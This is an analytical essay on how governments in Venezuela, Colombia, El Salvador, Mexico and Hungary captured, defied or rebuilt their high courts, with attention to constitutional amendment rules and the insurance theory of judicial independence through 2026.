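### The study of 45,474 decisions

Antonio Canova and three other Venezuelan lawyers examined 45,474 decisions to count how often the packed tribunal ruled against the government. The decisions came from the Constitutional, Political-Administrative and Electoral chambers, the three that can directly control other branches of the state. *Red justice in numbers* (Caracas Chronicles, 2014) reports that the lawyers found no ruling against the government. Press accounts differ slightly on the period studied, but the lawyers' own summary, submitted to the United Nations by Un Estado de Derecho, covers 2005 to 2013 and attributes 20,798 of the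 decisions to the Constitutional Chamber.

The total is less informative than it looks, because courts issue many routine orders in which nobody can have been asking the judges to overrule the government. But suppose that only 1 percent of the decisions, about 455, involved serious challenges. If each challenge had even a 1 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all of them failed would be only about 1 percent. The result is therefore hard to explain by luck, even under these very cautious assumptions.

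Selection is a better alternative explanation, since people with strong cases may have stopped suing. However, Caracas Chronicles' *Crafting a Chavista Court* (2009) reports that the opposition was still going to court five years after the packing. The finding also depends on what the lawyers counted as a ruling against the government, and they were open critics of the tribunal. The data begin after the packing, so they cannot show a change. The best evidence of one is the 2002 coup ruling, which the tribunal would surely not have issued in 2006.

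A captured court can still be divided. The 2009 account describes justices competing bitterly for business, favours and the right to place allies in lower courts. Several had become clients of particular legislators. The justices could fight over these things because the government cared mainly about other cases.

No one can calculate a compliance rate for this court. The government had no adverse rulings to obey.

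### The tribunal against the legislature

In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, just enough for a two-thirds majority. Nicolás Maduro, who had succeeded Chávez in 2013, remained president. Caracas Chronicles' *Gerrymandering the Judicial Branch* (2015) had described a plan for the outgoing Assembly to appoint 13 justices, which it did two weeks before the new one met. The law professor Carlos García Soto had explained that the opposition would struggle to reverse the appointments because the tribunal could nullify anything the Assembly decided, and the Assembly could not dismiss a justice without the Citizen Power, which the government controlled.

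The Electoral Chamber then suspended the election of the deputies from the state of Amazonas, three of them from the opposition, which left the opposition with 109 seats and without a two-thirds majority. When the Assembly swore the deputies in anyway, the tribunal held it in contempt and declared its acts void. According to Caracas Chronicles' *The Game the TSJ is Playing* (2016), the tribunal also invented a rule that the executive had to approve the economic viability of every bill before the Assembly could debate it.

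In late March 2017 the Constitutional Chamber announced that it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself, or choose who would, for as long as the contempt lasted. The Organization of American States called the rulings an alteration of the constitutional order, according to the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers (ICJ 2017). Venezuela's attorney general, Luisa Ortega, until then an ally of the government, said the same. The tribunal withdrew the most contested passages within days but did not give the Assembly its powers back. More than 100 people died in the months of protest that followed.

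The partial retreat suggests that public objections from members of the governing coalition can limit even a captured court. But Maduro never had to announce that he would ignore the legislature, because judges had told officials that its laws were void.

### The 2024 election and Maduro's removal

After the July 2024 presidential election, the electoral council declared Maduro the winner but did not publish results by polling station. The opposition published tally sheets from most of the voting machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning about two thirds of the vote. Maduro asked the tribunal to settle the matter, and in August it upheld his re-election. *Judicial system*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), describes the tribunal as effectively captured and most of its justices as ruling-party members or former officials.

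On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro and flew him out of the country. That night the tribunal ordered Vice President Delcy Rodríguez to take over as acting president, as Buenos Aires Times' *Venezuela's Supreme Court orders VP Delcy Rodríguez to temporarily take charge* (2026) reported. Nobody had asked it to rule. A permanent vacancy should have led to a new election. I-CONnect's *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela After Maduro* explains that the judges avoided this by calling Maduro's removal a "forced absence", which they did not treat as a vacancy under the constitution. The ruling kept Maduro's allies in office without a vote that they might well have lost.

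### Who will choose the next justices

The number of seats has kept changing. A 2022 reform cut the tribunal from 32 justices back to 20, and Brasil de Fato reported that 12 of the 20 people chosen were already on the tribunal. According to ICJ (2026), the reform also unconstitutionally extended some justices' terms. In May 2026 the Assembly raised the number of seats back to 32.

On 12 August, in talks backed by the United States, Rodríguez's government and part of the opposition agreed to annul that process and start again, according to MercoPress' *Venezuela's government and opposition agree to renew the Supreme Court* (2026). The opposition's best-known leader, María Corina Machado, did not take part in the talks. The agreement did not mention the electoral council or political prisoners.

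Venezuela's new judicial nominations committee has 23 members: 11 legislators and 12 representatives of universities, bar associations and other non-governmental groups (JURIST, *Venezuela National Assembly expands judicial nominations committee*, 2026). The constitution says members should represent different sectors of society. The national academy of law and politics still considers the committee's composition unconstitutional (Academia de Ciencias Políticas y Sociales, *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de Ley de reforma parcial*, 2026).

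The committee's chair called the 1,343 applications unprecedented, according to PSUV's *Comité de Postulaciones Judiciales culmina fase de recepción de credenciales* (2026), on the ruling party's website. At least 16 of the 20 sitting justices applied, including the tribunal's president, even though the constitution allows only one term. They also include the justice who read out the January order in favour of Rodríguez, according to La Verdad's *Más del 80 % de actuales magistrados chavistas del TSJ se postula* (2026). Three human rights groups have challenged 39 candidates who sat on the tribunal between 2010 and 2026, and the opposition politician Tomás Guanipa filed objections to 100 candidacies on 6 December, as reported by Diaz (2026) in *Tomás Guanipa impugna 100 candidaturas para magistrados del TSJ*.

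A committee member told Venezuelan television that applying did not guarantee selection and that people with blemished records would very probably drop out. He expected a shortlist around 17 December, according to La Verdad's *Comité prevé entregar lista de preseleccionados al TSJ* (2026). The list then goes to the Citizen Power and then to the Assembly, where government supporters hold a large majority after a 2025 election that most of the opposition boycotted. Even if the committee keeps bad candidates off the list, it cannot make the Assembly choose the best of those who remain.

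### What Venezuela does to the insurance theory

Chávez had good reason to fear losing power in the spring of 2004, and he packed the tribunal. This fits Popova's finding that weak incumbents put more pressure on judges. It fits less well with the insurance theory, which predicts that he would have wanted independent judges.

The details of the recall help to explain why. If Chávez lost the vote before 19 August, the end of his fourth year, the country would hold a new election. If he lost after that date, his vice president would serve out the term. The vote took place on 15 August. It was unclear whether a recalled president could stand in the new election. The tribunal would have decided that question, so controlling it might have allowed Chávez to keep the presidency.

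But Chávez won the recall vote with 59 percent, and he looked secure by the time the Assembly appointed the 17 new justices in December. Arrieche's removal in June fits Popova's argument, but the December appointments fit the insurance theory at least as well. Venezuela is therefore a less clear counterexample than the date of the law suggests.

The theory also assumes that a court will protect whoever loses, and Chávez had little reason to believe this. When his opponents briefly held power in 2002, they dissolved the tribunal on their first day. The tribunal later declined to try the officers who had overthrown him. He therefore had little to gain from keeping it independent, even if he expected to lose.

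This problem got worse with time. The more a government jails its opponents, the more its leaders have to fear from losing office, and in Epperly and Zeng's formula greater fear means more demand for an independent court as insurance. But an independent court protects former leaders only from unfair punishment. Officials who expect a fair trial to convict them need loyal judges or an amnesty. In 2015, after losing an election, the governing party sought a kind of insurance by appointing 13 more of its own people to the court.

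### Three other governments with large majorities

A slim legislative majority captured Venezuela's tribunal with an ordinary vote. Three other Latin American presidents were more popular than Chávez was in 2004 and had more support in their legislatures, but the results were very different.

| Country | Government's majority | Rule for amending the constitution | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
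| Colombia, 2010 | Allied parties won about two thirds of the Senate; 85 of 166 House members backed a third term | For this route, a majority of each chamber, court review and a referendum | The court blocked the referendum and the president left office |
| El Salvador, 2021 | 56 of 84 seats, or 64 votes with allies | A majority in one legislature, then two thirds in the next | The legislature replaced the constitutional judges without an amendment |
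| Mexico, 2024 | 364 of 500 deputies; 86 of 128 senators voted in favour | Two thirds of members present in both chambers, and most state legislatures | The government amended the constitution and voters elected new judges |

Colombia had the lowest amendment threshold of the three, so a rigid constitution does not explain why its court survived. In El Salvador, Bukele did not initially need an amendment. In Mexico, the government met a demanding threshold and passed an amendment that rebuilt the whole judiciary.

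### Colombia: a popular president obeys

Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002 and became very popular as guerrilla violence fell. The constitution limited him to one term. Congress amended it in 2004 to allow a second, the Constitutional Court accepted the change, and he won again in 2006. His supporters then collected about four million signatures for a referendum on a third term, which Congress approved in September 2009. The supporters argued that judges should not stop voters from keeping a president they wanted.

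On 26 February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the referendum law by seven votes to two. It found that the campaign had spent far more than the law allowed and that Congress had changed the question after people had signed the petition. The court also held that a third term would damage the constitution's basic structure, partly because a president who stayed for 12 years would influence the choice of too many of the officials meant to check him. Uribe said that evening that he accepted the decision.

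Respect for judges is unlikely to be the only reason Uribe obeyed. His intelligence service had spied illegally on Supreme Court justices who were investigating his allies in Congress. But he could not have defied the Constitutional Court's ruling alone. Electoral officials would have had to organise a referendum the court had forbidden, then print his name on a ballot, with the presidential election only three months away. The legislators who had supported him had their own candidates ready. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won in June with 69 percent of the vote, so most of Uribe's coalition kept power without him. It probably also helped that the court had earlier allowed him a second term, which made it difficult to portray the judges as his enemies.

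Congress banned presidential re-election again in 2015. The presidency has since passed to Uribe's ally Iván Duque, then to Gustavo Petro on the left in 2022 and Abelardo de la Espriella on the right in August 2026. The court has continued to rule against presidents, and in 2023 it struck down part of Petro's tax reform. The insurance theory would predict that courts survive where power changes hands like this. Uribe himself may have benefited from the courts' independence. In August 2025, with Petro in power, a judge sentenced him to 12 years of house arrest in a witness-tampering case, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in October.

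### El Salvador: one evening in May

In 2020 the Constitutional Chamber of El Salvador's Supreme Court ordered President Nayib Bukele to stop detaining people for breaking the pandemic lockdown. He defied the order, saying he would not let five judges decide whether Salvadorans lived or died. The chamber kept ruling against him, because his party then had almost no seats in the legislature and could not change the court.

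In February 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party, New Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's legislature. On 1 May, its first day, the new legislature voted, with 64 votes in favor, to remove all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber. It then dismissed the attorney general, whose office had been investigating members of the government. The judges ruled that night that their removal was unconstitutional, but police had already escorted their replacements into the building.

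The government argued that the judges had put lives at risk by obstructing its response to the pandemic, and that the old parties had chosen them in deals among themselves. The constitution allowed two thirds of the legislature to remove judges for specific legal causes, but that does not justify removing every judge in the one chamber that had been ruling against the president, on the first day and without a hearing. Many Salvadorans still approved, and Bukele was so popular that voters were never likely to punish him.

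In September 2021 the new judges of the Constitutional Chamber, which Bukele had previously defied, ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, though several articles of the constitution appeared to forbid it. He won in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, and his party took 54 of the legislature's 60 seats. Constitutional amendments had until then needed the approval of two successive legislatures, but the party changed the rule so that three quarters of a single legislature was enough. In July 2025 it used the new rule to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen the president's term to six years and bring the next election forward to 2027.

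### Mexico: electing every judge

Mexico's Supreme Court blocked several of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's main policies, including an electoral reform and the transfer of the National Guard to the army, both in 2023. In February 2024 he proposed a constitutional amendment to have voters elect every judge in the country. His party, Morena, and its allies won about 55 percent of the congressional vote in June, which gave them 73 percent of the seats in the lower house. The Senate passed the amendment in September by 86 votes to 41, with the vote of an opposition senator who changed sides, and the state legislatures quickly approved it.

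López Obrador and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, argued that the courts were corrupt, that judges gave jobs to their relatives, and that elected judges would answer to the public. Nepotism was a well-documented problem, and many American states elect judges. But the amendment went well beyond nepotism. It ended the terms of all sitting Supreme Court justices, cut the court from 11 members to nine, and created a tribunal that could discipline judges for their decisions.

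In October a federal judge ordered Sheinbaum to remove the amendment from the official gazette, and she refused. At the end of that month Congress amended the constitution again so that no court could review a constitutional amendment. This jurisdiction stripping came days before the Supreme Court was due to decide the challenge to the judicial reform.

On 5 November the court considered a compromise that would have let voters choose Supreme Court justices but not lower judges. It needed eight of the 11 votes and got seven. Alberto Pérez Dayán, whom observers had expected to support it, voted with the three justices closest to the government. As with Roosevelt and the gold cases, nobody knows whether Sheinbaum would have obeyed a ruling against her, though her refusal in October suggests that she might not have.

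Mexico held its judicial election on 1 June 2025. Only about 13 percent of the electorate took part, which weakens the claim that judges would now answer to the public. Voters had to choose among thousands of candidates for 881 federal posts, and before the election people handed out printed lists of whom to pick. All nine winners of Supreme Court seats appeared on such lists. Three of them were already on the court and had usually sided with the government.

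The new justices took office in September 2025. In November they rejected appeals by companies belonging to Ricardo Salinas Pliego, a billionaire critic of the government, and left them with a tax bill of about 48 billion pesos. The government wanted that result, but it may also have been right about the tax. The amendment scheduled the election of the remaining federal judges for 2027. By then the new court should have heard more cases that the government could tolerate losing, and perhaps a few that it badly needed to win.

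## 2010 to 2026: Hungary's captured court and the majority that followed

Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two thirds of its members can amend the constitution without a referendum. In April 2010 Fidesz, the party led by Viktor Orbán, won about 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats. It could then rewrite almost any rule that protected the courts, so it seldom needed to disobey a court. In 2026 a rival party won its own two-thirds majority and used it against judges Fidesz had chosen.

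### How Fidesz remade the Constitutional Court

Until 2010 a committee with a member from every party group in parliament nominated constitutional judges, so the parties usually had to compromise, as Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) explains. Fidesz changed the rule so that it held two thirds of the committee as well as two thirds of the chamber, which let it both nominate and elect judges on its own.

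The first serious clash was over a 98 percent tax that parliament imposed in 2010 on public-sector severance payments above 2 million forints (about €7,000), including payments people had already received that year. The court struck the tax down on 26 October. The same day, Fidesz's parliamentary leader proposed ending the court's power to review tax and budget laws. In November parliament amended the constitution so that the court could review such laws only for breaches of a few rights, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. Those rights did not include the right to property, which a taxpayer would normally rely on.

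Parliament then passed the tax again and made it retroactive by five years. In May 2011 the judges ruled that taxing income from earlier years in this way violated human dignity, one of the rights they could still use to strike down a tax. The ruling got around the jurisdiction stripping, but the same argument would not have worked against an ordinary unfair tax. Fidesz's new constitution, the Fundamental Law of 2011, kept the restriction on the court for as long as public debt exceeded half of GDP. Hungary's debt has been above that level ever since.

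In 2011 Fidesz also enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and elected five new ones that summer. In 2013 it abolished the age limit of 70, which had applied since the court's early days, including for sitting judges. By the spring of 2013 it had chosen most of the court's judges.

### Ordinary judges, and what the European courts changed

At the start of 2012, the retirement age for ordinary judges fell from 70 to 62. More than 200 judges had to leave within a year, many of them from senior posts. The Constitutional Court annulled the rule by a narrow majority that July, but most of the affected judges had already been dismissed, and the ruling did not reinstate them.

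In November 2012 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, also ruled against Hungary. Spuller (2026), in *Hungary's Constitutional Boomerang*, points out that it objected to the abruptness of the change, not to a lower retirement age as such. Judges had good reason to expect to serve until 70. In response, Parliament lowered the age to 65 more gradually and offered the dismissed judges reinstatement or compensation. But those who had run courts could return to their old posts only if nobody had filled them, and many judges took the compensation.

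András Baka, president of the Supreme Court, had publicly criticised several of the government's reforms, including the new retirement age. The Fundamental Law renamed his court the Kúria and ended his term three and a half years early. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe, not the EU, found that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression and his right to challenge the dismissal in court. It awarded him €100,000 in damages and costs. By then his successor had held the post for more than four years.

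Hungary's data protection commissioner had a similar experience. The government cut his term short at the same time as Baka's. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, but he was compensated, not reinstated.

The Hungarian government kept nearly all the posts it had wanted, even though it did much of what these rulings required. A simple compliance rate would therefore make the European courts look stronger than they were. The dismissals took effect at once, while the rulings came between ten months and four and a half years later. If a court can only award money after the event, a government can treat the damages as the price of opening up a post, and €100,000 is very little to pay for control of a supreme court.

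### Four decisions, from resistance to accommodation

A two-thirds majority can overrule any judgment by writing the opposite into the constitution. A constitutional court can therefore limit such a majority only if it can review constitutional amendments. In Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), the constitutional scholar Tímea Drinóczi traces the Hungarian court's position on such review through four decisions.

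The first, decision 61/2011, concerned the amendments that had allowed the 98 percent tax and taken away the court's jurisdiction. The judges warned that parliament was abusing its power to amend the constitution, and reminded it of Hungary's international obligations. But they held that they could check only whether parliament had followed the rules for passing an amendment, and it had.

Decision 45/2012, in December 2012, was much bolder. Fidesz had passed a set of "Transitional Provisions" alongside the Fundamental Law and declared them part of it. If the judges had accepted that label, they could not have annulled the provisions. Instead, they examined whether the provisions fell within parliament's authorisation to adopt them, which covered only the change from the old constitution to the new one. The court annulled those that were not transitional. Drinóczi calls this creative resistance.

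Parliament replied in March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment. It moved many of the annulled provisions into the Fundamental Law itself, where nobody could dispute their status. It added the clauses that had ended the terms of Baka and the data protection commissioner, and backdated them to January 2012. It also expressly limited the court's review of amendments to procedure.

Opponents challenged the Fourth Amendment, and in decision 12/2013 the majority reviewed it under the restriction that the amendment itself had introduced. One dissenter, András Bragyova, objected that the amendment's validity should depend on the constitution as it stood when parliament voted, which contained no such restriction. The majority added that fundamental rights and international law still bound parliament, but did not treat them as limits that a court could enforce.

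The cautious decision came only five months after the bold one. In that time the text became much clearer and judges chosen by Fidesz became a majority on the court, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more. Either way, Bragyova's argument shows that the judges had another option.

By the time of decision 22/2016 the court was helping the government. Fidesz had lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015. In November 2016 it failed to pass an amendment protecting Hungary's "constitutional identity", which it wanted for a dispute with the EU over asylum seekers. Within weeks the court declared that, even without the amendment, it could review whether the effects of EU law violated that identity. Parliament added the protection of constitutional identity to the Fundamental Law in 2018, after Fidesz had regained its two-thirds majority. The court had made a constitutional change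 that Fidesz could not pass at the time, which is one of the uses Sobreira lists for a captured court.

But the same gap in Fidesz's majority also led it to share the choice of four judges, who were elected in 2016 with the support of a small opposition party, LMP, according to Népszava. They were the only judges since 2010 whom Fidesz had not chosen alone.

### The same majority in other hands

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) describes the result as a mirror image of the previous election.

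| Election | Largest party | Share of the vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | About 70% |

The electoral system explains why every winner in the table got at least two thirds of the seats. Since Fidesz changed the system in 2011, more than half the seats have come from single-member districts, where the leading candidate wins outright. The winning party also gets credit on its national list for the votes its candidates did not need to win. These rules helped Fidesz while it came first, but when it lost in 2026, it got 26 percent of the seats with 38 percent of the vote.

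Fidesz had prepared for defeat by filling public offices with its allies. Spuller counts five ways to bring a new law before the Constitutional Court, and people from Fidesz or chosen by it controlled all five. A quarter of the members of parliament could refer a law, as could the prosecutor general, the commissioner for fundamental rights and the president of the Kúria. The president of the republic, Tamás Sulyok, could send a law to the court before it took effect. Péter Polt, Orbán's chief prosecutor for 15 years, had presided over the court since 2025.

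Magyar asked the heads of these institutions to resign by the end of May. Sulyok refused, and in June he asked the court whether parliament could use a constitutional amendment to end an official's term. Seven judges asked to withdraw from the case because of conflicts of interest, and Polt took it off the agenda. Fidesz had filled the court and chosen Sulyok as president, but the court avoided the question when it had an early chance to protect him.

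Parliament passed the 16th Amendment on 15 June. It limits prime ministers to eight years in office, counted from 1990, which bars Orbán from returning (Charter 97, *Legislation Has Blocked Orban's Path To Returning*, 2026). It also began to dismantle the foundations to which Fidesz had transferred universities and other public assets, putting them out of reach of later governments.

The 17th Amendment followed on 13 July. It ended Sulyok's term and limited his successor's to five years, or less if a new constitution comes into force sooner. The table shows how the amendment changed the Constitutional Court, according to the official text, Országgyűlés' *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026), and Népszava's account of the nomination rule.

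| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 15 | 15 |
| Length of term | 12 years | 9 years, for new judges only |
| Age limit | None | 70, for sitting judges too |
| Who elects the court's president | Parliament | The judges, for three years |
| Review of tax and budget laws | Only for a few rights | No special restriction |
| Who nominates judges | A committee the majority controls | No change |

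Four judges were already over 70 and had to leave on 1 September: Polt, Mária Haszonicsné Ádám, Miklós Juhász and Zoltán Lomnici. A fifth, Csaba Hende, lost his seat on the court in July. According to Gondola's *Lejárt négy alkotmánybíró megbízatása kedden* (2026), a constitutional judge must be eligible for election to parliament. The amendment disqualified anyone who had served in parliament for 12 years or won a seat there three times, and Hende, a former Fidesz defence minister, had been a member from 2002 to 2025.

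According to the government's explanatory note, the amendment restored the original age limit, which Fidesz had abolished in 2013 because several of its judges would otherwise have had to retire before their 12 years were up. But when parliament restored the limit in 2026, it knew exactly whom the change would remove.

### The court refuses to help Fidesz

Fidesz and its Christian Democrat ally asked the court to annul four parts of the two amendments. When the judges ruled in mid-August, 14 of the 15 had joined the court under Fidesz. Only Pál Sonnevend, whom parliament had elected in July to replace Hende, was Tisza's choice. The court rejected all four petitions without examining their substance.

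The majority relied on the restriction that Fidesz had introduced in 2013. Parliament had passed the amendments with enough votes, and the required people had signed them. Sulyok had signed the one that ended his own term, because the constitution let him refuse only if he found a procedural fault. The petitioners argued that a clause dismissing one man was not really a constitutional rule, so the restriction should not protect it. The court answered that deciding this would require reviewing the clause's content, which it had no power to do. According to Zoltai (2026), in *Mindegyik Fidesz-beadványt elutasította az Alkotmánybíróság*, the judges also noted that the Fundamental Law has no "eternity clause", a provision that nobody may amend, and they declined to refer the case to the European Court of Justice.

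Polt and Tünde Handó dissented in all four cases, and Attila Horváth in three. The vote was closest on the president's removal, where two more judges joined them, making five dissents (infoGyőr, *Visszautasította az Alkotmánybíróság az alaptörvény-módosítások elleni Fidesz-KDNP-s beadványokat*, 2026). Polt wanted the court to ask first whether the disputed clauses were genuine constitutional rules, as it had done in decision 45/2012. He also cited decision 22/2016 as proof that the court could adapt its doctrine to new circumstances. Drinóczi objects that decision 45/2012 restrained a dominant majority, while decision 22/2016 served one. Horváth went further and found limits on parliament in Hungary's historical constitution, including the medieval doctrine of the Holy Crown.

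The argument that an amendment should be judged by its substance rather than its label had worked against Fidesz in 2012. Fidesz needed the same argument in 2026, but the Fourth Amendment stood in the way.

Several judges disliked the amendments but still voted to reject the petitions. András Patyi wrote that as a scholar he found some of the amendments constitutionally doubtful, but that as a judge he had no power to review them. Ildikó Hörcherné Marosi compared the speed of the amendments with Fidesz's methods in 2011 and argued that only constitutional culture really limits a majority of this size.

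At least three things could explain why judges who owed their seats to Fidesz would not help it. They may simply have followed the text of the 2013 restriction, which is clear. Drinóczi suggests that doing so was also convenient, because a bolder ruling would have forced them to say what they thought of the Orbán years. Or they may have feared a majority that could amend the constitution again to remove them. Fidesz favoured the last explanation and called the court "beheaded and intimidated". Windisch and Haszán (2026) observed in *Minden fideszes beadványt elkaszált az Alkotmánybíróság* that only Hende had left by then, though four others already knew their leaving date.

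All three explanations predict the same result, so the rulings cannot settle which is right. They also do not show whether Tisza would have obeyed a ruling against it. The same selection problem makes Roosevelt's gold cases hard to interpret.

### Who sits on the court now

Parliament elected five more judges on 15 September by 137 votes to 6, with Fidesz refusing to take part. Four took their seats at once, and the fifth replaced Ágnes Czine when her term ended in mid-November.

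| How the judges came to the court | July 2026, before the amendment | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz alone | 11 | 5 |
| Fidesz with LMP's support | 4 | 4 |
| Tisza alone | 0 | 6 |

Judges chosen under Fidesz therefore still have a nine-to-six majority and could strike down ordinary laws that Tisza passes. But they have not acted as a bloc. On 2 November the court elected Sonnevend president by secret ballot, according to infoGyőr's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke* (2026). Tisza had chosen only five of the 15 judges by then, so if everyone voted, he needed at least three votes from the others. Some of them may have adjusted to the change of power, as Helmke's Argentine justices did. Others may just have thought that Sonnevend, a respected professor of international law, was the best candidate.

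The court's balance will probably change by the end of 2028, when the 12-year terms of the four judges elected in 2016 expire. If Tisza still has two thirds of parliament and fills those seats alone, it will have chosen ten of the court's 15 judges.

### Why loyal judges gave Fidesz so little protection

Hirschl's account of entrenchment, in which a declining elite leaves power with judges who share its outlook, assumes that the next government cannot easily change the court, but Hungary's could. Loyal judges are useful to a party in opposition mainly if the new government lacks the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. Suppose they are worth 10 to the losing party if the winner lacks that majority and nothing if the winner has it. Their average value is then 8 if one winner in five gets two thirds, but only 1 if nine in ten do. Every winner since 2010 has had two thirds under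 Hungary's electoral rules, so the system Fidesz built made the party's own entrenchment almost worthless.

Fidesz had also removed a doctrine that might have saved it when it restricted the court's review of constitutional amendments in 2013. The restriction was useful then because some of the judges were still resisting. Once Fidesz's own choices controlled the court, the restriction did little for the party and left it more vulnerable if it lost power. Fidesz could have repealed the restriction at any time before the election, or raised the threshold for amendments. A three-quarters threshold would have required 150 votes, nine more than Tisza has, but it would have worked only if changing the threshold also required three quarters. Parliament had overlooked this in 1995, when it required four fifths of members to agree on how to prepare a new constitution, and Fidesz repealed that rule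 with two thirds in 2010.

I can only guess why Fidesz left this gap. After four straight victories it may have expected to win again, and a higher threshold would have constrained the party too.

A captured court also has few defenders. According to Népszava, most of the public and the legal profession agreed with Magyar that the court had lost its independence. This fits Driscoll and colleagues' finding that Hungarians were indifferent to court rulings during the pandemic. Such voters had little reason to punish a new government for replacing the judges. Magyar would have found it much harder to remove judges whom other parties had helped Fidesz choose.

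### Whether Magyar is repairing the damage or repeating it

Nóra Chronowski, a constitutional lawyer, defends President Sulyok's removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She argues that the measure was exceptional and temporary, and served to restore the rule of law. Tisza had promised it in its manifesto, so voters had given the party a mandate for it. Sulyok could have stood for the office again. He had signed the 15th Amendment in 2025 without comment, though it let a minister suspend some people's citizenship and gave the government a basis for banning Budapest Pride. He invoked limits on the amending power only when his own term was at stake. Parliament elected Chronowski to the Constitutional Court two months after she published this, which doesn't make her argument wrong but means she is no longer neutral.

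Sulyok argued in a letter of more than 20 pages to the Venice Commission that a Hungarian president has no political responsibility and so cannot be removed on political grounds. The constitution already had a procedure for a president who deliberately broke the law. If a majority can avoid that procedure by amending the constitution, a president who vetoes its laws has no real protection.

Drinóczi takes a position between the two. In *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players*, written before the amendment, she found Sulyok's removal hard to justify, because a Hungarian president can delay laws but not block them permanently, and he had not shaped the old system. She thought the case against constitutional judges was stronger, because they could annul the laws that reform depended on, and several of their rulings, for example on elections, had helped to weaken democracy.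 But she wanted each judge's record to be assessed separately. The editors of Fundamentum, a Hungarian human rights journal, similarly asked for proof, in a proper procedure, that an official had served the move to autocracy.

The age limit removed Lomnici, who dissented in none of the August cases, but left Handó, who dissented in all four and had run the administration of the ordinary courts for most of the 2010s. Its advantage is that it looks neutral and applies to Tisza's judges too. But it is much the same device that Fidesz used against ordinary judges in 2012, and it gave the four judges about six weeks' notice. Spuller had recommended a gradual timetable and compensation for this reason, though he doubted that the EU directive behind the 2012 ruling covers constitutional judges, who serve fixed terms.

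The eligibility rule is harder to defend because it ended a judge's term over how long he had previously been a politician. TASZ (2026), the Hungarian civil liberties union, argued that a limit on who may stand for parliament was too basic to decide without a real public debate. The government had published its draft on 22 June, three weeks before the vote.

Fidesz called the election of the new judges another mockery of Hungarian constitutionalism. Its own record weakens that criticism, since it had used an amendment to dismiss Baka and a nomination committee to fill the court. But Fidesz having done something first does not make it acceptable. Amnesty International's Hungarian branch and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which had no such record, also objected. They accepted that Sonnevend was well qualified, but said Tisza had kept Fidesz's nomination rule, so the new judges would also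 be one-party judges.

Outside observers have been cautious. Sadurski, a constitutional scholar who has written about Poland, thinks Magyar has chosen to "fight fire with fire" and leaves open whether this will be good for Hungarian democracy. He also warns that the party's 70 percent of the seats exaggerates its support, since it won 54 percent of the vote. Jaraczewski, of Democracy Reporting International, calls the removals "perilous but necessary" in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026).

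I think the methods resemble those of 2010 to 2013 more than the results do. Tisza restored the Constitutional Court's power over tax and budget laws, which Fidesz had removed, and let the court's judges choose their president again instead of parliament. The amendment also requires parliament to choose the Kúria's leader from candidates nominated by judges. A government that only wanted obedient courts would have had no reason to do any of this. The rule for nominating the Constitutional Court's judges is the main evidence on the other side, and it matters more than the rest, since a party that picks every judge may not mind giving the court more power. Tisza has promised a new constitution. The changes of summer 2026 will look like a repair if that constitution makes the parties agree on judges again. Otherwise, the next party to win two thirds of the seats will have two precedents for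 choosing the judges alone.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, may influence the choice. It first planned an urgent opinion on Sulyok's removal, then postponed it to October. After the Hungarian government also asked about the new constitution, the commission postponed the opinion again, to its meeting of 11 and 12 December, according to Sereg (2026), in *Nemcsak Sulyok Tamás, hanem a Tisza-kormány kérdéseire is válaszol a Velencei Bizottság*. The commission's opinions are not binding, and this one will come almost five months after Sulyok's term ended, though in time for the new constitution.

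### What the frozen EU money achieved

From late 2022 the EU withheld billions of euros from Hungary over corruption, judicial independence and other concerns. This was a stronger means of pressure than European court judgments. Damages for a dismissed judge, for example, had cost the government almost nothing.

Before the election, Hungary made a limited reform to get withheld EU money. In 2023 parliament strengthened the National Judicial Council, a body made up mostly of judges that supervises the administration of the ordinary courts. That December the European Commission released about €10.2 billion, the day before an EU summit at which Orbán could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament suspected a political bargain and took the Commission to court. Orbán then made few further concessions, and Hungary permanently lost just over €1 billion at the end of 2024.

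The pressure hardly affected the Constitutional Court. Spuller reports that at least €18 billion was still frozen in May 2026, and that Hungary had to meet 27 milestones by August to receive money. The milestones covered matters such as corruption prosecutions and judges' salaries, but none dealt with the five routes by which Fidesz's appointees could bring reform laws before judges Fidesz had chosen. The Commission had asked for changes it could easily check, and a government could make many of them without giving up control of the highest court.

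The frozen EU money became a more effective incentive for reform after Orbán lost the election. He would have had to weaken his own hold on power to get it, whereas Magyar had campaigned on bringing it home and wanted most of the same reforms anyway. By early November the transport minister could announce the renovation of ten railway stations near Lake Balaton because EU development funds had become available. The freeze may also have helped Magyar win, since Hungary's public finances and health care were in poor condition and he could blame Orbán for losing the money. But voters had many other complaints, and the evidence here doesn't separate the effect of the freeze from the effect of those complaints.

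The deadline also gave the new government a reason to hurry just when its critics wanted longer consultation, because part of the money, Jaraczewski notes, was close to expiring in July. Spuller advised the Commission to pay in stages, and to pay for constitutional amendments it had verified instead of ordinary laws that the old appointees could still challenge. Parliament passed the first such amendments within weeks, but they kept the procedure Fidesz had designed for nominating constitutional judges.

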